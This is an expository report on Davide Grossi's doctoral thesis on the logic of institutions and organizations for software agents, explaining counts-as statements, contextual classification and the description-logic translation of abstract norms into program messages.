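# Davide Grossi's doctoral thesis "Designing Invisible Handcuffs": a logic of institutions and organizations for software agents

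## What the thesis asks, and the research it came from

*Designing Invisible Handcuffs* (2007) is Davide Grossi's doctoral thesis on the logic of institutions and organizations. It belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous computer programs, called agents, interact to carry out complex tasks. People coordinate through institutions and organizations such as courts, markets, hospitals and firms. Grossi asks what these are, and wants an answer precise enough for an engineer to design equivalents for programs.

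Grossi defended the thesis at Utrecht University on 17 September 2007, with John-Jules Meyer as main supervisor and Frank Dignum as co-supervisor. Meyer, Dignum or both co-wrote the papers from 2004 to 2008 in which Grossi developed the same ideas. Grossi's later work has moved towards group decisions. The University of Groningen lists Grossi as Professor of Collective Decision Making and Computation, with expertise that includes social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a collective choice.

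The title alludes to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the image for how people who seek their own gain can bring about a public good that none of them intended. Grossi borrows the idea of invisibility. A university has buildings, people and papers, but the institution is none of these, so nobody can point at it as they would at a tree. The "handcuffs" are the limits that institutions and organizations set on what individuals do, and they are just as hard to see. Unlike the invisible hand, which nobody designs, handcuffs for software have to be written down.

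An online marketplace where the buyers and sellers are programs shows why software might need institutions. Each program comes from a different company, and the marketplace's operator can't rewrite it. A program that couldn't decide for itself what to buy would also be of little use to its owner. Still, the operator needs buyers to pay and sellers to deliver. So the agents must remain autonomous while the system as a whole behaves in some desirable way. Grossi starts from the observation that human societies developed institutions and organizations for this purpose.

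### Rules that regulate and rules that create

In this report, a norm is any rule of an institution, including rules that do more than command. Grossi builds on the American philosopher John Searle, who distinguished regulative rules from constitutive ones in *Speech Acts* (1969). A regulative rule requires, permits or forbids behaviour that could exist without the rule. A rule against eating with one's fingers is regulative, because people ate before there were table manners. A constitutive rule makes a new kind of behaviour possible. Without the rule that defines checkmate, two people could still push pieces around a board, but neither could checkmate the other. Searle thought that money, marriage and promises also depend on constitutive rules, and he gave these rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C". Grossi calls a statement of this form a counts-as statement.

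The distinction is less settled than the chess example suggests. Sileno observes that many authors have tried to define the two notions more closely without reaching agreement.

Searle also distinguished brute facts, which hold without any institution, from institutional facts, which hold only because of one. Grossi, Dignum and Meyer illustrate the difference with cars in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures* (2007), a conference paper from four months before the defence. It is a brute fact that cars have wheels. A car's status as a vehicle, in the technical sense that a statute might use, is institutional because the law imposes it. They take the word "impose" from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that moral entities arise when people add something to physical things that are already complete.

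In a multi-agent system, the brute facts concern messages and procedures. For example, it is a brute fact that a program has run protocol number 56, and an institutional fact that it holds a certain role as a result. The paper also gives an everyday example, in which ticking box 4 on form 2 counts as agreeing that researchers may use one's personal data.

Constitutive and regulative rules usually work together, as Grossi and Dignum (2004) show with the rules on organ transplants in *Abstract and Concrete Norms in Institutions*, a Utrecht technical report with an early version of the theory. A constitutive rule can determine whether a regulative rule applies. Under the Spanish regulation, being at least eighteen counts as being of legal age, and an authorized hospital may remove an organ if the donor is of legal age and some other conditions are met. A constitutive rule can also determine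 how someone complies. If a donor must consent before the transplant, and signing form 32 counts as consenting, then a donor who signs has met the obligation. If there is no other way to consent, signing the form is itself obligatory.

In 2004, an institution was a theory made up of conditional statements about duties and permissions and conditional statements about classification. The thesis simplifies this by treating institutions as systems of constitutive rules, and the norms for agents' conduct come from the classifications that these rules impose. *A Formal Road* explains how a classification can yield a prohibition. The institution classifies some states of the system as violations, and an action is forbidden if it always leads to such a state. This reduction allows a single kind of statement to express both classifications and norms, which matters a good deal if a machine is to check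 the result, though one may question whether a duty is only a label on what follows its breach.

### Truth in a context

The formal treatment starts from the context, the last part of Searle's formula. In logic, a possible situation is one way all the facts under discussion might stand. Suppose the only facts that matter are whether Anna has signed form 32 and whether she has consented to donate a kidney. There are then four possible situations. The hospital's rule is that signing the form counts as consenting.

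| Has Anna signed? | Has Anna consented? | Does the situation fit the hospital's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The context of the hospital's rule is the set of three situations that fit it. A statement is true in the context if it is true in all three. "If Anna has signed, Anna has consented" is true in the context, but "Anna has consented" is not, because the context includes the last row, where Anna has neither signed nor consented. At another hospital, where donors use a different form, the second row may be possible, and then the first statement is not true in that hospital's context either.

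Grossi and Dignum had put this into symbols in 2004. Write W_c for the set of situations that make up context c, and □_c A for "A is true in context c". Then

□_c A holds if and only if A holds in every situation in W_c.

They required that W_c never be empty. An empty set would contain no counterexample to any statement, so every statement would count as true there, even a contradiction. The definition also ensures that what holds under an institution's rules doesn't depend on where the question is asked. A clerk in Amsterdam who asks what holds under the Utrecht hospital's rules gets the same answer as a clerk in Utrecht, even if their hospitals classify the same act differently. This is useful for a theory of many institutions because one can state a disagreement between them without first deciding who is right.

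But if Anna has consented in every situation where she has signed the form, then she has also consented in every situation where she has signed the form and burned it. Grossi and Dignum did not want a counts-as rule to allow that inference. They thought of such a rule as close to a definition, in which only consenting goes with only signing, and they gave it its own conditional on top of the operator □_c. A year later, in *Modal Logic Investigations in the Semantics of Counts-as* (2005), Grossi, Meyer and Dignum treated counts-as statements as classifications that hold only with respect to a context. The inference is hard to reject for classifications. If cars are vehicles, for example, then red cars are vehicles. Both intuitions have some merit, and the three soon concluded that "counts as" has more than one meaning.

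### What designers lacked

Artificial intelligence researchers were already using logics built on possible situations to describe single agents. In the usual analysis, an agent believes something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible, and desires and intentions are analyzed similarly. Two such systems, BDI_CTL and KARO, gave everyday psychological words defined meanings. According to *A Formal Road*, theories of this kind fostered program architectures and programming languages for agents.

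Grossi and colleagues saw nothing that served the same purpose in open systems of many agents. Designers spoke of "institutions" and "organizations", but mostly as a heuristic when first sketching a system. A designer might give one program the role of "manager" without making clear what that role meant for it or for any other program.

This lack causes the most trouble when someone wants to know whether a finished system obeys the law. Legislators prefer abstract words such as "consent", which stay usable for a long time and across many cases. Programmers work with forms, messages and procedures. Grossi and Dignum had argued in 2004 that verifying whether an organization implements an institution's norms requires an explicit translation between the two vocabularies. The formula "consent is obligatory" doesn't help with that translation, however precise the logic of "obligatory" is.

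Grossi, Dignum and Meyer grant that the view of institutions as sets of norms was "nothing original", and software engineers already had formal tools for specifying electronic institutions, such as ISLANDER. The complaint about ISLANDER is that its users could state norms only at the concrete level of the finished system, with no formal link back to the abstract norms behind them. The three also thought a more basic question was insufficiently understood, which was what it means for a multi-agent system to be under a set of norms at all.

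### The people working on norms for agents

Many researchers were working on related problems, and several of their meetings took place in Utrecht. In July 2005 the city hosted two workshops, one on norms and institutions for agents and one on organizations. Boissier, Padget and colleagues (2006) published the papers from both in a single volume, *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. The next volume, from Noriega, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, covers the 2006 meetings in Hakodate and Riva del Garda. In July 2006 Utrecht also hosted a workshop on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Meyer co-edited its proceedings, which include Grossi, Meyer and Dignum's *Counts-as* (2006), the first paper to separate a classificatory from a constitutive reading of counts-as statements.

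A seminar held from 18 to 23 March 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, shows the breadth of the field. The *07122 Abstracts Collection* (2007) by Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre includes a temporal logic by Thomas Ågotnes and co-workers that can express that something is obligatory under a particular normative system. Nicoletta Fornara, speaking about sanctions, argued that autonomous agents can't be assumed to comply, so a system needs enforcement to be predictable enough for its participants to use. Joris Hulstijn's case was the control of a Dutch public health insurance network. Rodger Kibble argued that open societies of agents without an accepted authority need some form of peer pressure.

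Many of these speakers dealt with obligations and how to express or enforce them. Grossi's talk, joint work with Meyer and Dignum, was about an earlier step, in which an institution determines what an agent's act counts as. The accompanying paper, *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules* (2007), separates three readings of counts-as statements. A journal version, *The many faces of counts-as*, followed in June 2008.

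The thesis most closely related to Grossi's also comes from Utrecht, where Huib Aldewereld completed it on 4 June of the same year. *Autonomy vs. Conformity* (Aldewereld, 2007) deals with police and judicial intelligence, where agents decide for themselves whether to share privacy-sensitive information but must all keep to the law. Developers commonly write such laws straight into the code, so when the law changes, someone has to search every design step and all of the code for the places it affected. Aldewereld instead proposes an electronic institution that represents the norms explicitly, which needs some way to secure compliance. It can confine the agents to procedures that are known to comply, which is close to what the field calls regimentation (building a system so that a norm cannot be broken), or it can monitor the agents and punish violations. Aldewereld argues for monitoring, because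 fixed procedures severely reduce the agents' autonomy.

The two projects overlapped. Grossi and Aldewereld had written *Ontological Aspects of the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions* (2006) with Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum. Aldewereld's distinction also helps explain the metaphor in Grossi's title. Real handcuffs regiment, since the wearer has no choice. The institutions in *A Formal Road* specify, among other things, the states in which an agent is violating the norms, which would be pointless if no agent could reach such a state. An agent can therefore slip the invisible handcuffs, but it is then classified as a violator.

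### Two claims and a comparison

The thesis makes one main claim about institutions and another about organizations. Grossi defines an institution as a contextual terminology, a set of statements about which concepts fall under which others, valid within one context. The counts-as statements make up this terminology. Anna's hospital has a very small one, in which signing form 32 falls under consenting. Another hospital under the same national law may accept a different act as consent. Because institutions can classify a shared domain differently in this way, Grossi bases the rest of his theory on an analysis of context. The phrase "contextual terminology" goes back at least to *Contextual Terminologies* (2005), a paper that Grossi, Dignum and Meyer wrote for a London workshop.

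For organizations, Grossi concentrates on structure, which he represents as a multi-graph, a set of points where two points can have several lines between them. The points are roles and the lines are relations of different kinds, so a manager and a clerk might have one line for orders and another for information. Grossi attaches logical formulas to the graph that describe a transition system, meaning the states a system can be in and the steps from one state to the next. These formulas specify how the structure affects the agents' activities, so that an arrow from manager to clerk is no longer just a loose metaphor.

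Describing organizations in both graph theory and logic allows them to be compared in two ways. Graph theory gives numbers for comparing their structures, and logic shows what types of interaction each puts in place. Work on this part of the theory had started by 2005, when Grossi, Dignum and colleagues published *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*.

The thesis ends by comparing the two notions to show which aspects of social interaction each emphasizes. The 2004 report uses Utrecht Hospital to illustrate why they should be kept apart. The agents who run the hospital, with their roles and procedures, are an organization. The regulations in force there are an "institutional form" that the organization instantiates. Utrecht Hospital also instantiates the more general form that Dutch regulations lay down for all hospitals, and Amsterdam Hospital instantiates that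 general form but not Utrecht's own. An organization can therefore instantiate several sets of rules, each of which may have other organizations under it. In 2004 Grossi and Dignum left the formal analysis of organizations aside and described them simply as agents with procedures. By 2007 roles and the relations between them had replaced procedures, and *A Formal Road* could set out how to refine an institution's abstract norms, step by step, into an organizational structure.

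## Cars as vehicles: three meanings of "counts as"

In 2006 Grossi and colleagues built their analysis of counts-as statements around a short inference. Under some system of rules, self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles. Cars always count as self-propelled conveyances. Therefore, cars count as vehicles under that system.

The inference is uncontroversial, but "counts as" means something different in each line. The premise about self-propelled conveyances is a constitutive statement, a rule that somebody laid down and that helps define "vehicle" in that system. The premise about cars is a classificatory statement, which is true whatever the rules are. The conclusion is a proper classificatory statement, which depends on the rule but needn't appear in the statute. The thesis draws this distinction with bikes instead of cars, as Sileno, Boer and van Engers report in *Revisiting Constitutive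 Rules* (2018).

A legislature could attach each duty directly to each kind of conveyance, but using the word "vehicle" takes fewer rules. The legal philosopher Alf Ross explained this in 1957 with an invented tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. The tribe could drop the word and still purify the same people. Grossi and Andrew Jones calculate the saving in rules in their chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013). Connecting n facts directly to m consequences takes n × m rules, while connecting them through a middle term takes n + m. For ten kinds of conveyance and six duties, that is sixteen rules instead of sixty.

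### The definitions at work

Write A → B for "if A, then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. Write [c]A for "A is true in every situation in context c", the notion that Grossi and Dignum wrote as □_c A in 2004. Let u be the context that contains all situations, and −c the set of situations outside c. Γ is the institution's set of rules. "A counts as B in c" can then mean any of the following:

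- Classificatory: [c](A → B)
- Proper classificatory: [c](A → B) ∧ ¬[u](A → B)
- Constitutive: A → B is a member of Γ, and [c]Γ ∧ [−c]¬Γ ∧ ¬[u](A → B)

A classification only has to hold throughout the context. A proper classification must also fail somewhere outside it, which makes it specific to this institution. A constitutive statement must be one of the rules that define the context. The part [c]Γ means that all the rules hold in every situation in c, and [−c]¬Γ means that at least one of them fails in every situation outside c. Together they make c exactly the set of situations that satisfy the rules. Grossi and Jones trace this use of a whole rule set back to the philosopher Mario Ricciardi, who held that no rule is constitutive in isolation.

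A small model shows how the readings differ. It describes one object by whether it is a car, whether it is self-propelled and whether it is a vehicle. This gives eight combinations, but two are impossible because they contain a car that isn't self-propelled, which leaves six situations. Γ contains only the rule "if self-propelled, then vehicle".

| Situation | Car? | Self-propelled? | Vehicle? | In the context? |
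|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes |

The rule fails in situations 2 and 4, so the context consists of the other four situations. Situation 5, which could be a horse cart, belongs to the context because the rule makes self-propulsion sufficient but not necessary for being a vehicle.

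| Statement | Classificatory? | Proper classificatory? | Constitutive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars count as self-propelled conveyances | Yes | No, it is true in all six situations | No |
| Cars count as vehicles | Yes | Yes, it fails in situation 2 | No, it is not in Γ |

The condition on −c is needed because c could otherwise contain only situation 1. The rule would then hold throughout c, but so would "everything is a car", which the rule doesn't imply. The condition excludes this choice of c because the rule also holds in situations 3, 5 and 6, which would be outside c.

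Every proper classification is a classification. Every constitutive statement is also a proper classification, because a member of Γ holds wherever Γ does. Nothing is constitutive in the universal context, because a statement that holds in all situations can't also fail in one. The last two results need the clause ¬[u](A → B). Grossi and Jones leave it out of their constitutive formula in 2013, although they still state that constitution implies proper classification. Without the clause, a legislature could make "cars are self-propelled" constitutive by writing it into a statute, even if it already held in all situations.

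Classification is transitive. If cars are self-propelled in c and self-propelled things are vehicles in c, then cars are vehicles in c. This inference can fail for proper classification. Suppose the law adds that only self-propelled things are vehicles, which removes the horse cart from the context. Then cars properly count as vehicles, and vehicles properly count as self-propelled. But cars are self-propelled in every context, so they don't properly count as self-propelled.

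In 2006 Grossi and colleagues could only conjecture that their logic was complete. According to Grossi and Jones, the logics behind all these definitions have since been proved sound and strongly complete. A logic is sound if its axioms never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and strongly complete if anything that follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, can be derived from them.

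### Who married the couple?

Jones and Marek Sergot published the first logic of counts-as statements in 1996. One of their examples is a problem for anyone who equates counting-as with classifying. A priest has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual. If someone else gets the priest to perform it, the couple is married. Jones and Sergot did not want to conclude that this person also had the power to marry people, writing that "institutional power is not transferable in that way."

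This case has the same structure as the car example. Getting the priest to perform the ritual always involves a ritual, just as being a car always involves being self-propelled, and the institution's one rule links the ritual to marriage. The same six situations apply, with "car" replaced by "someone gets the priest to act", "self-propelled" by "ritual", and "vehicle" by "married". So the third party's act counts as marrying the couple in the classificatory and proper classificatory senses, but not in the constitutive sense. This seems right, since the couple is in fact married whenever someone gets the priest to perform the ritual, and the classification means only that. If the power to marry a couple belongs to the person whose act the rules mention, only the priest has it.

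Jones and Sergot got the result they wanted by instead taking "A counts as B in c" as a primitive conditional, written A ⇒_c B, and choosing principles for it that seemed plausible. One may replace A or B with a logically equivalent description. If A counts as B and as C, it counts as "B and C", and if A and C each count as B, so does "A or C". The conditional is also transitive. But one may not freely add conditions to A, so even if the ritual counts as B, it doesn't follow that the ritual performed at someone's instigation does. Nor may one weaken B. As Sileno and colleagues recount, Jones and Sergot thought it would be bizarre if the declaration that marries a couple also counted as guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple is married.

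That conclusion does follow under the classificatory reading. Grossi and Jones find that proper classification resembles Jones and Sergot's conditional much more closely, and differs mainly in having a weaker form of transitivity. But the two are less alike than this suggests, because adding a condition to a proper classification, or weakening its conclusion, yields another proper classification unless the new statement is already true in all situations. Proper classification therefore still allows the example of a marriage at someone's instigation. It also allows the disjunction about Nixon, provided the ritual could take place with no marriage and no impeachment. Only the constitutive reading excludes both.

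The two theories also differ on what an agent may infer when the ritual actually takes place. Jones and Sergot have an operator D_c, where D_c A means that A is a constraint of institution c, or roughly that A is the case as far as c is concerned. They connect it to their conditional with two principles:

(A ⇒_c B) → D_c(A → B)

(A ⇒_c B) → (A → D_c A)

Let A be the ritual and B the marriage. If the ritual counts as marriage and has taken place, the upper principle gives D_c(A → B) and the lower one gives D_c A. Together they give D_c B, so the couple is married as far as c is concerned. In Grossi's logic, nothing follows from the ritual alone. If we add that the present situation satisfies Γ, then B follows, with no operator in front.

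Grossi's version has fewer parts, but it is less convenient when two institutions classify the same event differently. Suppose the ritual makes a couple married in one state and leaves them unmarried in another. In Jones and Sergot's logic, both results can hold in a single situation, since D_c B and D_d ¬B are compatible. In Grossi's, "married" is either true or false in a situation, so no situation that includes the ritual satisfies both states' rules. A designer would need two terms, one for each state's meaning of "married".

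### Does the wording of a rule matter?

Whether a statement is constitutive depends on the exact formulas in Γ. Suppose a drafter replaces "if self-propelled, then vehicle" with "if not a vehicle, then not self-propelled". The new rule is logically equivalent to the old one, so it selects the same four situations. But "self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles" is no longer constitutive, because its formula is no longer in Γ. If the drafter instead keeps the original rule and adds "if car, then vehicle", the context again stays the same, but "cars count as vehicles" becomes constitutive.

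This problem is limited because equivalent rule sets define the same context, and so produce the same classifications and proper classifications. Anything that is constitutive under one set is at least a proper classification under the other. A program that checks whether a particular car falls under the statute will give the same answer for either wording.

Wording does matter when someone amends the rules. If a statute's general rule that self-propelled conveyances are vehicles is repealed, motor scooters stop counting as vehicles, and so do cars unless the statute lists them separately. In 2009, Grossi, Guillaume Aucher and others addressed such changes with a logic for adding and removing the counts-as statements that specify a context.

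It is harder to accept that a power could depend on wording. If a parliament restated its marriage law in an equivalent form, the statement that links the ritual to marriage could stop being constitutive, even though the parliament didn't mean to strip priests of their office. The constitutive reading also has very little logic of its own. If Γ contains "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", it needn't contain "if A, then B and C", so constitutive statements don't satisfy even the weak principles that Jones and Sergot's conditional shares with classification. The constitutive reading identifies the stated rules, but one needs classification to reason from them.

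### Belief rules and exceptions

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre treat a normative system as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals. Its constitutive norms are belief rules, and its regulative norms express its goals. Both are ordered pairs (a, b), and a set of pairs takes facts as input and gives conclusions as output. The output of the constitutive norms becomes the input of the regulative ones. For example, if the belief rules include (self-propelled, vehicle) and the goals include (vehicle, stays out of the park), the input "self-propelled" yields a duty to stay out of the park.

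This neatly separates the roles of the two kinds of norm. But Boella and van der Torre don't investigate what "counts as" itself means. Their usual system starts from the pairs the institution has laid down and derives further pairs from them, much as Grossi separates the members of Γ from what follows from them. One of its derivation rules lets one add conditions freely, so the system also contains the inference that worried Jones and Sergot.

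Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo start instead from the idea that legal rules have exceptions. In an example that Grossi and Jones adapt from their work, an officer's declaration normally makes a couple married. But under a second rule, which takes priority, the couple is not married if they threatened to kill the officer.

If both rules go into Γ as plain conditionals, no situation with a declaration under threat can satisfy them both, so the context contains none. It is then true in the context both that a declaration under threat counts as marriage and that it counts as no marriage. The remedy is to write the exception into the rule: "if there is a declaration and no threat, the couple is married". This works for exceptions the drafter has thought of, but each new one means changing the rule again. Jonathan Gelati and co-authors have a conditional that tolerates exceptions from the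 start, and Grossi and Jones suggest reading it as "it normally follows from C that X is classified as Y". That is probably closer to how courts use statutes. A designer who wants a program to behave predictably may still prefer a list of exceptions to a rule that always leaves room for more.

Grossi and Jones compare seven groups of theories. Only two, Grossi's own and one by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues, define "counts as" in terms of simpler notions and start from models. The rest take it as primitive. Lorini and colleagues keep much of Grossi's proper classification but replace truth in a context with acceptance, so that a rule is in force only if the members of the institution accept it. Grossi's contexts leave out acceptance, so a statute that everyone has forgotten still selects its situations as well as any other.

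The chapter also includes a fourth, ascriptive reading, which Grossi added after the thesis. Here B must be a newly introduced concept, and the test is whether the classification would still hold in the context if one "forgot" the vocabulary of B. This reading partly captures the idea that institutions create concepts as well as sort things under them. However, Grossi and Jones still list how new words enter an institution's language as an open problem.

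### The bid and the raised hand

Sileno and colleagues object that classification is not enough when an event brings about an institutional fact that persists independently of the event. A bike is a vehicle for as long as it is a bike. But raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, and the bid still stands after the bidder lowers the hand.

Grossi's logic is consistent with this case. "If the hand is up, there is a bid" allows situations with a bid and no raised hand, just as the rule about self-propelled conveyances allows the horse cart. But the objection is right that there is a gap. The rule also allows the bid to vanish as soon as the hand comes down, because nothing in the definitions connects one situation with the next.

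Rules about actions close part of this gap. One rule can classify the act instead of the state, so that raising a hand is a kind of bidding, and another can make a bid stand after any act of bidding. Grossi's treatment of the auction has rules about actions and their effects. Sileno and colleagues also classify events, since their schema for such cases is that an event of one type counts as an event of another type. The remaining disagreement is about persistence. A logical specification has to include, in some form, that lowering a hand, coughing or leaving the room does not cancel a bid. Sileno and colleagues use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens sit in places until a transition moves them. Raising a hand puts a "bid" token in its place, where it stays by default. They concede that their notation is less efficient for static cases such as the bike, where it needs extra machinery to keep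 the facts consistent.

Grossi had already acknowledged the gap by then. The 2013 chapter lists the relation between counts-as and action first among its open problems, and mentions a 2011 proposal by Andreas Herzig, Lorini and Nicolas Troquard to embed counts-as statements in a logic of agency. The resulting logic can express that an agent performs one action by performing another, as when a bidder bids by raising a hand.

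Sileno and colleagues propose that institutional facts supervene on brute ones, meaning that nothing institutional can change unless something brute changes too. In their own example, an auction, every hand is down before the bid and down again a minute later, but now there is a bid. The position of the hands at a given moment therefore doesn't determine the institutional facts. If supervenience holds here, the institutional facts must depend on the history of the auction.

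## A ban on discrimination: from an abstract norm to program messages

The definitions behind the car example deal with one situation at a time. Rules for a computer system also have to cover what programs do, which is to move from one situation to the next. Grossi and colleagues add these steps in the conference paper *A Formal Road*, where they trace a legal norm down to the messages a program sends. The example below comes from that paper, not the thesis, though Grossi lists the tool they use, description logic, among the thesis's keywords.

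The norm forbids a set of public web services from discriminating between users by citizenship. The finished system can send message 33, which accepts a requester, and message 38, which rejects one, but it has no command called "discriminate". The designer has to decide which uses of these messages the norm forbids, and record the decision so that someone else can check it.

Grossi and Dignum had raised the same problem in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, using a ban on discrimination by age. A designer who takes such a ban literally will check that no program performs the action "discriminate". Every system passes, because programs don't have such an action. Their real case is Dutch police law, which limits whose personal data the police may enter in a register of severe criminality. A separate model regulation lists the kinds of data allowed there, such as financial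 data and data on nationality. Grossi and Dignum read this list as a translation of "personal data" that holds for this register and may not hold for another.

### An institution as a TBox

Description logics are a family of logics for stating which categories fall under which others. The one in *A Formal Road* has two kinds of category. A state type is a set of states of the system, such as those in which the requester is Dutch. An action type is a set of steps, each a pair made up of the state before and the state after. The sign ⊑ stands for inclusion, so SEND33 ⊑ ACCEPT means that every sending of message 33 is an acceptance. A finite list of inclusions is called a TBox, short for "terminological box".

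Complex types come from simple ones:

- ∀α.C contains the states from which every α step ends in a C state. A state from which no α step is possible also belongs to it.
- α ⊔ β contains the steps that belong to α or to β.
- α ∘ β contains the steps made up of an α step followed by a β step.
- id(C) is a test, which changes nothing and is possible only in a C state.

Together these give a conditional action:

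if C then α else β = (id(C) ∘ α) ⊔ (id(¬C) ∘ β)

In words, either C holds and α happens, or C doesn't hold and β happens.

An institution, in this paper, is a TBox whose vocabulary has two parts. The brute terms, such as SEND33, come from the programmer's description of the system, and the institutional terms include ACCEPT and "violation". A bridge axiom either has a brute term on the left of ⊑ and an institutional term on the right, or is half of a definition, where the inclusion runs both ways. All other axioms use only institutional terms. The bridge axioms are the counts-as statements of this system, and a designer who replaces them gets a different institution with the same abstract norms. In the car example, situations satisfied the rules, but here whole systems of states and steps satisfy them, and each such system is one way to implement the institution.

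The ban also needs a formula for "forbidden". In the 1950s, the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed expressing obligation without a special operator. As King (2016) summarizes the idea in *Governing Governance*, "p is obligatory" becomes "necessarily, if not p, then there is a violation". Meyer later applied this reduction to actions, and *A Formal Road* takes its definition of "forbidden" from that work. An action is obligatory if every step of any other type ends in a violation state.

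For one server and one requester, the institution then looks like this:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀DISCRIMINATE.violation ≡ ⊤ | From any state, every discriminating act ends in a violation |
| Dutch ⊑ ∀DISCRIMINATE.accepted | If the requester is Dutch, discrimination ends in acceptance |
| ¬Dutch ⊑ ∀DISCRIMINATE.¬accepted | If not, it ends in non-acceptance |
| if Dutch then ACCEPT else REJECT ⊑ DISCRIMINATE | Deciding by citizenship counts as discriminating |
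| SEND33 ⊑ ACCEPT | Sending message 33 counts as accepting |
| SEND38 ⊑ REJECT | Sending message 38 counts as rejecting |

Two more axioms ensure that accepting leaves the requester accepted and that rejecting doesn't.

Suppose a programmer now writes a server that sends message 33 to Dutch requesters and message 38 to everyone else. Take any step of this program. If the requester is Dutch, the server sends message 33, which is an acceptance, and accepting a Dutch requester is one branch of the conditional action that counts as discriminating. If the requester isn't Dutch, the server sends message 38, which is a rejection, and rejecting a foreigner is the other branch. It follows that

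if Dutch then SEND33 else SEND38 ⊑ DISCRIMINATE

and so, by the ban, every run of this code ends in a violation state.

The example has no bridge axiom for "Dutch". The term must be institutional under the paper's definition, because it appears with ACCEPT and REJECT in an axiom that isn't a bridge axiom. A real server would test a brute fact, such as whether a country field contains "NL". An inclusion axiom stating that every requester with "NL" in that field is Dutch would cover the acceptances but not the rejections, since a requester with an empty field might still be Dutch. The designer would have to make having "NL" in the field equivalent to being Dutch, which the definition allows.

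### Why paying ten euros isn't discriminating

Some translations are plainly wrong. Grossi and Dignum had given the example of wearing a red hat as a way to consent to a transplant. The bad translation in *A Formal Road* is

PAY10 ⊑ DISCRIMINATE

which turns every payment of ten euros from the requester to the server into an act of discrimination. Whatever is true of all discriminating acts is then true of these payments, so two further statements follow:

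Dutch ⊑ ∀PAY10.accepted

¬Dutch ⊑ ∀PAY10.¬accepted

A Dutch requester who pays gets in and a foreigner who pays the same amount doesn't, which is not what paying means. The program that decides by citizenship has these effects, so it passes the same test.

A plain inference rule makes such mistakes harder to see. In Grossi and Dignum's earlier system, a translation rule takes a fact at a concrete level and adds a fact at a more abstract one. The rule "If the donor wears a red hat, conclude that the donor consents" would run just as well as the rule about form 32. A bridge axiom is written in the same language as the axioms about effects, so one can work out what they imply together.

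However, the semantics alone doesn't rule out the bad axiom, because its odd consequences are consistent with the other axioms. A person has to notice that they are odd. Software could catch the mistake only if the designer also wrote down what paying does. Suppose the TBox stated that anyone who pays is accepted and that anyone can pay at any time. A foreigner who paid would then be both accepted and not accepted, so no foreigner could pay. Since anyone can pay, it would follow that there are no foreigners and every requester is Dutch, a result that a program can flag.

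Grossi and Dignum had let a stronger translation rule override a weaker one. The new method loses this ability because inclusions, like the plain conditionals in the car example, have no exceptions. If SEND33 ⊑ ACCEPT is in the TBox, message 33 counts as an acceptance even when the server sends it by mistake.

### The server that accepts everyone

The translation that the paper recommends has a more serious problem, which Grossi and colleagues don't mention. A conditional action is the union of its two branches, and if a union falls under DISCRIMINATE, each branch does too. The axiom about deciding by citizenship is therefore equivalent to a pair of separate axioms:

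id(Dutch) ∘ ACCEPT ⊑ DISCRIMINATE

id(¬Dutch) ∘ REJECT ⊑ DISCRIMINATE

Accepting a Dutch requester is thus discrimination, whatever the server does with anyone else, and so is rejecting a foreigner. The axioms about effects settle the remaining cases. Discrimination towards a Dutch requester always ends in acceptance, so rejecting one can't be discrimination. For the same reason, accepting a foreigner can't be. The ban then has the following results for four possible servers:

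| Server's policy | Dutch requester | Foreign requester |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the Dutch | Violation | Violation |
| Accept everyone | Violation | No violation |
| Reject everyone | No violation | Violation |
| Accept only foreigners | No violation | No violation |

A server that never breaches the ban must discriminate against the Dutch. The paper's example concerns bias in favour of the Dutch, so one might add a mirror-image axiom for the opposite bias. Rejecting a Dutch requester or accepting a foreigner would then be impossible if the axioms about effects stayed in place, and every answer to anyone would be a violation if they were removed.

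Discrimination is a property of a server's policy. Whether a server discriminates depends on what it does with this requester and on what it would have done if the same person had held a different passport. An action type is a set of steps, and an inclusion holds or fails for each step separately. When a Dutch requester arrives, a server that accepts everyone and a server that accepts only the Dutch take the same step, so no classification of steps can distinguish them at that point. Adding loops, which the language lacks, wouldn't help, because a long run is still a pair of a first state and a last state.

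A designer could instead attach the norm to the act of installing a program. Installing any program that decides by citizenship would then count as discriminating, and the violation would occur once, when the server goes into service. The designer would have to drop the axioms about effects, since installing a program doesn't itself accept anyone. But someone would still have to determine, outside the logic, which programs decide by citizenship, a question the translation should have answered. The method works better for norms about single acts, such as consenting to a transplant or paying for a purchase.

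### What a computer can decide

Checking the derivation about messages 33 and 38 takes a few lines, but finding out whether a statement follows from an arbitrary TBox is much harder. The basic task is satisfiability, which means deciding whether any system that satisfies a given TBox could have a state of a given type. Other questions reduce to this one. For instance, to find out whether a program always ends in a violation, one checks whether there could be a state from which it ends without one.

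Grossi and colleagues point out that satisfiability in their full logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every formula, whether some model satisfies it. The logic is undecidable because its inclusions between action types, in their general form, can relate one sequence of actions to another. The problem concerns what holds in every possible implementation, so it matters less to a designer who has a single finished system with finitely many states. A program can list that system's steps and check them against each axiom.

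For that question, the paper identifies a small fragment of the logic that a computer can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The fragment keeps "and" for state types, the impossible state type ⊥, and ∃α.C, which means that some α step leads to a C state. It also lets a sequence of simple actions count as another simple action. It has no negation, ∀ or conditional actions.

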